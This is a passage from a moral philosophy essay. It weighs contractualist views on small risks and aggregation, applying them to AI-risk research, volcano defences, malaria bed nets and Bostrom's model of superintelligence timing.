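Francis still has to explain why a small risk of death doesn't make broken fingers irrelevant. He does so by distinguishing three things philosophers have meant by the strength of a claim. A claim's *aggregative strength* is how much it adds to the total if it is relevant. Its *relevance-retaining strength* is its ability to remain relevant beside other claims, and its *irrelevance-making strength* is its ability to make other claims irrelevant.

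The usual view takes these to be the same. On Francis's Ex Ante Claims, Ex Post Relevance View, the aggregative and irrelevance-making strengths depend on a person's expected loss, while the relevance-retaining strength depends on the worst harm the person might suffer. Applied to the cases so far, it gives these results:

| Whose claim | Weight in the total | Power to stay relevant | Power to exclude others |
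|---|---|---|---|
| One of Arthur's patients | Almost a full death | Death | Almost a full death |
| One of the 100 million citizens | One two-millionth of a death | Death | One two-millionth of a death |
| The islander | A tiny fraction of a death | Death | A tiny fraction of a death |
| A passenger in Late Train | A short delay | A short delay | A short delay |

The citizens might die, so their claims are relevant to the patients' claims. Together, the citizens' claims weigh as much as fifty deaths, against the patients' ten, so Arthur should fund the research. In Late Train, the man's claim still excludes the passengers' claims, because the worst the passengers face is a delay.

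The theory also permits the flight path. Suppose the islander's risk of death is one in 100 million and he has fifty years left to live. His expected loss is about 16 seconds of life, which is far too little to make a passenger's claim to save half an hour irrelevant. Francis can therefore agree with Curran about the island but disagree with her about Arthur.

This solution has a drawback. Suppose that one Californian, picked at random, will die unless we intervene, but we could instead use the same resources to spare everyone in Texas a migraine. No Californian has much of a claim, so Francis's theory implies that we should prevent the migraines if there are enough Texans. Joe Horton finds it bizarre to prioritize one identified life over any number of trivial harms but not to do the same for a life we can't identify.

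Francis replies with the example of in-flight entertainment systems. Air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015, on one estimate. If pollution is proportional to economic activity, making these systems causes between 100 and 330 deaths a year. It is far from obvious that we should stop making them. We would feel quite differently if making them leaked a chemical that was certain to kill several known people with a rare allergy. The example shows that our reactions differ, but some readers will take it as a reason to worry about the entertainment systems.

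Steuwer raises a different problem for any view on which tiny risks of death stay relevant. Suppose we can save only one of two dying people, and saving one of them requires calling an ambulance, which creates a tiny risk of death for someone else. If that risk is relevant, we must save the other person. Steuwer finds it implausible that such a small risk should determine who lives, just as it would be wrong to save one person rather than another because doing so also cures somebody's sore throat.

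Taken literally, Francis's theory also seems to bring back the verdict he wants to avoid in Late Train. If each passenger has a one-in-a-trillion chance of dying from the delay, death becomes the worst that each might suffer. The passengers' claims are then relevant, and their expected losses still include the whole half-hour delay, so with enough passengers we would have to let the man die. The natural fix is to treat the risk of death and the delay as separate claims, so that only the tiny risk stays relevant. This wouldn't change the verdict about Arthur, because death is the only harm at stake for the citizens.

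## Volcano defences, bed nets and AI policy: where the argument applies

### The city under the volcano

An argument that rules out Arthur's funding of AI research may also rule out much of what governments already do to keep people safe. Curran raises this problem in her chapter with a case called Natural Disaster. A volcano above a city of ten million people has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing them all. An expensive engineering project would remove the danger. The same money could instead treat Donald, a patient in a faraway city who will otherwise die.

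The project would save 5,000 lives in expectation. But it improves each resident's chance of survival by only one in 2,000, so on the ex ante view Donald's claim is about 2,000 times as strong as any resident's. The ex post view gives the same result. Either the whole city dies or nobody does, so we have to discount each resident's claim by 99.95%. If we compare claims one at a time, we must treat Donald and leave the city unprotected.

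Curran agrees that this would be hard to accept. It seems to her that governments must guard against such disasters, even if it diverts some money from people in urgent need. She offers two reasons why the ex post view might allow this without also allowing work on catastrophic risks.

One is that we can judge a whole programme of measures instead of each measure separately. In her case Lottery, you can either save one life or take one ticket in a lottery with N tickets, where the winning ticket saves 100,000 lives. When N is large but below 100,000, the ticket does more expected good, but it will probably save no one. In Grand Lottery, you can either save X lives or take one ticket in each of X such lotteries. If X is large enough, you will probably win at least once.

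If N is 2,000, as in the volcano case, entering 2,000 lotteries gives you a 63% chance of winning at least once, and entering 9,200 gives you a 99% chance. By entering 9,200, you would give up 9,200 lives and almost certainly save at least 100,000. A contractualist can accept this, because the claims on each side are nearly equally strong and Curran thinks contractualism lets us save the greater number in such cases. A government that protects many towns from floods, earthquakes and eruptions is in a similar position.

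Curran doubts that this could justify work on catastrophic risks, because each project changes the odds so little that a programme would need an impractical number of them. Arthur's donation has a one-in-two-million chance of saving anyone, so it would take about nine million independent projects like it to have a 99% chance of saving someone. The projects would also have to address different catastrophes, since the whole AI risk to his country is only one in a million.

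Her other reason is that the low chance of saving someone has a different source in each case. Earthquake-resistant buildings and evacuation plans work reliably when disaster strikes. They may save nobody this year, but the chance that they save someone grows over time. Our efforts to shape the far future are unlikely to succeed however long we wait, because we can't control it.

This is convincing for places with frequent earthquakes, but less so for the volcano. If the annual risk is 0.05%, there is only a 5% chance of an eruption in the next century. Arthur's research also halves the risk it addresses, so its chance of saving anyone is low mainly because the catastrophe is unlikely. In that respect it looks more like the volcano project than a failed attempt to control the future.

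Curran admits that judging whole programmes raises a problem for strict contractualists. It seems wrong to dismiss a programme with a 70% chance of saving lives, but a claim against death discounted by 30% is weaker than Donald's, so they can't treat the two claims as equal. She suggests that contractualists could either accept this limit or allow partial aggregation, so that many claims at 70% strength could outweigh a few at full strength.

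The other problem is that a programme almost certain to save thousands of people remains justified when we add a measure that achieves nothing, provided that the addition doesn't undermine the programme or result in too many lost lives elsewhere. Arthur's research would meet these conditions if a government added it to a large flood-defence programme, since only ten lives would be lost. Without a rule against such additions, Curran's defence of volcano projects also allows the work she wants to exclude.

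Neither of her reasons helps much on the ex ante view. Protecting other cities doesn't improve a particular resident's chances, and no resident lives long enough for the yearly risk to add up to a near-certainty.

### Do bed nets pass?

Bob Fischer and an anonymous collaborator apply the ex ante view to charity in Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* (2023). They argue that if contractualism is true, donors should generally choose the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which funds insecticide-treated bed nets, over efforts to reduce the risk of extinction.

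Fischer and his collaborator give an example in which Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. We can remove the risk either for Amy or for the 200. Helping the 200 saves two lives in expectation, four times as many as helping Amy, but Amy's claim is 50 times as strong as any of theirs and probably takes priority. Fischer and his collaborator think providing bed nets is like helping Amy, because it improves some people's chances much more than work to prevent extinction does.

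One reader objected in the comments that we would then have to choose far less efficient ways of saving lives over nets. Suppose Mary will almost certainly die of a rare disease unless we spend a billion dollars on a cure. That is about $3 per American, close to the price of a net. If a net gives someone a 0.3% better chance of survival, as the reader supposed, Mary's claim would be over 300 times as strong, so we should save her instead of buying some 330 million nets.

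The same reader later explained that 0.3% was meant for unusually vulnerable people and that the average was much lower. Figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell support this. GiveWell (2026) directed $427 million to charities in its 2025 reporting year and expects to save 86,000 lives across all the programmes it supported, or one for about every $5,000. For nets alone, GiveWell's *Why is it so expensive to save lives?* (2021) estimated that $4,500 would buy 1,001 nets, protect 1,431 people and save about one life. That is a 0.1% chance of saving a life per net, or 0.07% per person protected.

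However, a young child stands to gain more than the average person. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Long-Lasting Insecticide-Treated Nets (LLINs)* (2014) cites older trials in which nets prevented 5.53 deaths a year per 1,000 children protected. If that still holds, sleeping under a net for a year raises a child's chance of survival by about one in 180.

This is about 11,000 times what Arthur's research does for each citizen, so Fischer is right that the view favours nets over work like that. But Mary's claim is still about 180 times as strong as the child's. At $5,000 a life, a billion dollars spent on nets would save 200,000 people, yet the ex ante view without aggregation would require us to spend it on Mary. Anyone who uses this view to choose nets over preventing catastrophes must also choose treating the dying over nets, at almost any price.

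Partial aggregation may avoid this result. Harry could plausibly refuse to cross the road to save the choking child if crossing carried a one-in-180 risk of death. Claims to a net could therefore pass the Sacrifice Test, and if they are relevant, together they outweigh Mary's claim. Her claim is also outweighed on the ex post view, because children face mostly separate risks from malaria, so many nets will almost certainly save many lives.

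In the discussion of Mary's case, Fischer favoured an appeal to relevance too. Another reader asked whether the ex ante view would rank helping people in small communities above nets, and Fischer replied in part that people have weaker claims to large amounts of our resources than to small amounts. That principle would also weaken Mary's claim, but it needs an explanation. A cure's cost usually matters because the money could help other people, and the view doesn't let us add up their claims.

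He also said that he had compared only causes that effective altruist donors already support, and that contractualism might favour others. He called the problem of statistical lives "bad but not a dealbreaker", since he prefers to consult several imperfect moral theories instead of relying on one. He concluded that if we give any weight to views like contractualism, we probably shouldn't spend everything on preventing extinction.

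### When the risk is already high

Some people think the real risk from AI is much higher than the very low risk Arthur's citizens face. Curran replies that what matters is how much the risk is reduced. But she allows that a high risk could still strengthen people's claims, because if future people will probably be very badly off, we might give extra weight to even a small improvement in their prospects.

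Her reply is correct, but a higher risk also leaves more room for reduction, since nobody can cut a one-in-a-million risk by one percentage point. Fischer concedes in the Rethink Priorities post that work on AI "clearly beats global poverty work" if the risk to living people is high enough and we can reduce it enough. In 2023 he doubted that most people held such views about the risk.

Some people close to the technology now think the risk is high. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he considered current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's "AISN #81" (September 2026).

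Suppose everyone alive has a 10% risk of dying because of AI, and a government policy would remove a tenth of that risk. The policy would improve each person's chance of survival by one in 100, which is 20,000 times the improvement from Arthur's donation. A private donation that achieved a millionth of what the policy does would improve each person's chance by one in 100 million, a fiftieth of the improvement from Arthur's donation. With about eight billion people alive, the policy would save 80 million lives in expectation and the private donation would save 80.

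The policy probably passes the Sacrifice Test, because most people would let Harry stay on his side of the road if crossing it carried a one-in-100 chance of death. Passing removes Curran's main ground for excluding the claims, though it doesn't prove that they are relevant. The donation clearly fails. By Francis's figure for car journeys, a one-in-100-million risk is about a tenth of the risk of a single trip, and nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a risk that small.

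So a partial aggregationist might support the policy but tell each donor to treat ten dying patients instead, even if a million donors acting together could achieve as much as the policy. A reader of Fischer's post raised a similar worry, that nobody would work on climate change if everyone followed the view. Fischer answered that we must ask whether we owe such work to anyone when people with more pressing needs could use our help. That explains why each donor should treat the patients, but not why this should change when the same donors act as a group. Curran's own defence of disaster programmes suggests that we should sometimes judge many acts by their combined effect.

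On the ex post view, the policy still does badly. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the policy lowers the chance of that outcome by one percentage point, so we discount each person's claim by 99%. A dying patient's claim is then about 100 times as strong, and the patient wins if we compare claims one at a time. Treating the policy as part of a larger programme wouldn't change this, because even removing the whole 10% risk would leave a 90% discount.

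Curran's reasons conflict once we allow partial aggregation. The claims seem to pass the Sacrifice Test at a 99% discount, but the government still couldn't tell the patient that it expected to save anyone else. Curran would count claims discounted by 30% and exclude those discounted by 99.99995%, and a 99% discount falls between the two. This conflict doesn't arise for someone who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do. On their view, a ban that worked would save each person from near-certain death, so each person's claim would be about as strong as the patient's.

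### Living people and people who may never exist

The worked example counts only people alive today. Longtermists also care about future people, but extinction would leave no future people to suffer a loss. Curran holds the number of future people fixed, so her argument about their claims best fits disasters that would leave them worse off without changing how many there are.

Fischer and his collaborator grant for the sake of argument that people who may never exist have claims to our help, but they conclude that these claims are extremely weak. A man produces about two trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has about 350,000 eggs, so any particular child is very unlikely to exist even if we know who the parents will be.

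This reasoning proves too much unless we limit it. One reader recalled Derek Parfit's example in which someone leaves broken glass in the woods and a child steps on it 20 years later. Before the child's conception, the chance that this particular child would exist and get hurt was tiny. Fischer said a contractualist could still call it callous to leave the glass there. But if clearing it meant neglecting a living person's serious needs, the future child couldn't reasonably object.

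We can avoid these puzzles by asking what living people would gain. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters even if future generations don't matter. They think spending about $400 billion over a decade would reduce the risk of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of humanity, each American's risk of death would fall by 0.055 percentage points.

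Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation. At the US Department of Transportation's lowest value of $7 million per expected life saved, the total is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then discount it by 7% a year, as if all the benefits came at the end of the decade, and still get $646 billion. About 80% of that would go to Americans already alive.

Their calculation leaves out future people but still adds up small benefits to many living ones. If there were no dying patient to consider, someone who limits aggregation could reach the same conclusion by a different argument. Divided equally, the $400 billion cost is about $1,200 per American, while the reduction in risk is worth about $2,000 to each of them on the same discounted figures. The spending is therefore in everyone's interest ex ante, and nobody's claims have to outweigh anyone else's. Claims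 would conflict again if the money could have treated people who are dying now.

The table shows how much each option improves one person's chance of survival. These are the figures that matter ex ante, before anyone adds up claims.

| Option | Improvement for one person |
|---|---|
| Treating one of Arthur's patients | Almost certain rescue |
| The illustrative AI policy | 1 in 100 |
| A net for a young child, per year, in older trials | 1 in 180 |
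| A net for an average person, on GiveWell's 2021 figures | 1 in 1,400 |
| Shulman and Thornley's measures | 1 in 1,800 |
| The volcano project | 1 in 2,000 |
| Arthur's AI research | 1 in 2 million |
| The illustrative AI donation | 1 in 100 million |

### What delay could cost

Some policies reduce the risk from AI by slowing its development, which could also deprive living people of benefits. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, but would have about 1,400 if a superintelligent AI cured ageing and disease. On these assumptions, launching such a system now rather than never would raise their life expectancy if the risk of it killing everyone were below 97%. If it added only 20 years to their lives, the threshold would be 33%.

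Bostrom also asks how long we should delay a launch while safety research makes it less dangerous. In his basic model, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. He stresses in his introduction to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the paper leaves out other important factors.

Under Bostrom's assumptions, even a short delay can greatly reduce a person's expected life. At a 10% initial risk, lowering the risk by one percentage point gives the average person 14 more years of expected life. But if that person has a one-in-40 chance of dying each year before the launch, a year's delay takes away about 30 years. A policy that lowered the risk by one point would then be in their interest only if it delayed the launch by less than about five and a half months. The result depends heavily on the death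 rate. Bostrom says 170,000 people die every day, which is less than 1% of humanity a year, and at that rate a delay of about a year and a half would be worth it.

These benefits are far larger than those Curran considers when discussing faster progress. She supposes that bringing progress forward by five years might improve each person's life only slightly, which would give people weak claims to it. If Bostrom is right about what superintelligence could do, someone who will die this year without it would have a very strong claim to an early launch. At a 10% risk, launching now gives that person a 90% chance of survival, while waiting a year means certain death.

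Suppose that waiting a year would remove the entire risk. The dying person's claim to an immediate launch is about nine times as strong as anyone else's claim to avoid a one-in-ten chance of death. On the ex ante view without aggregation, we would have to launch now and accept a 10% risk of killing everyone. A partial aggregationist could refuse, because nobody has to run a one-in-ten risk of death to save a stranger, and billions of people would have a claim against running it.
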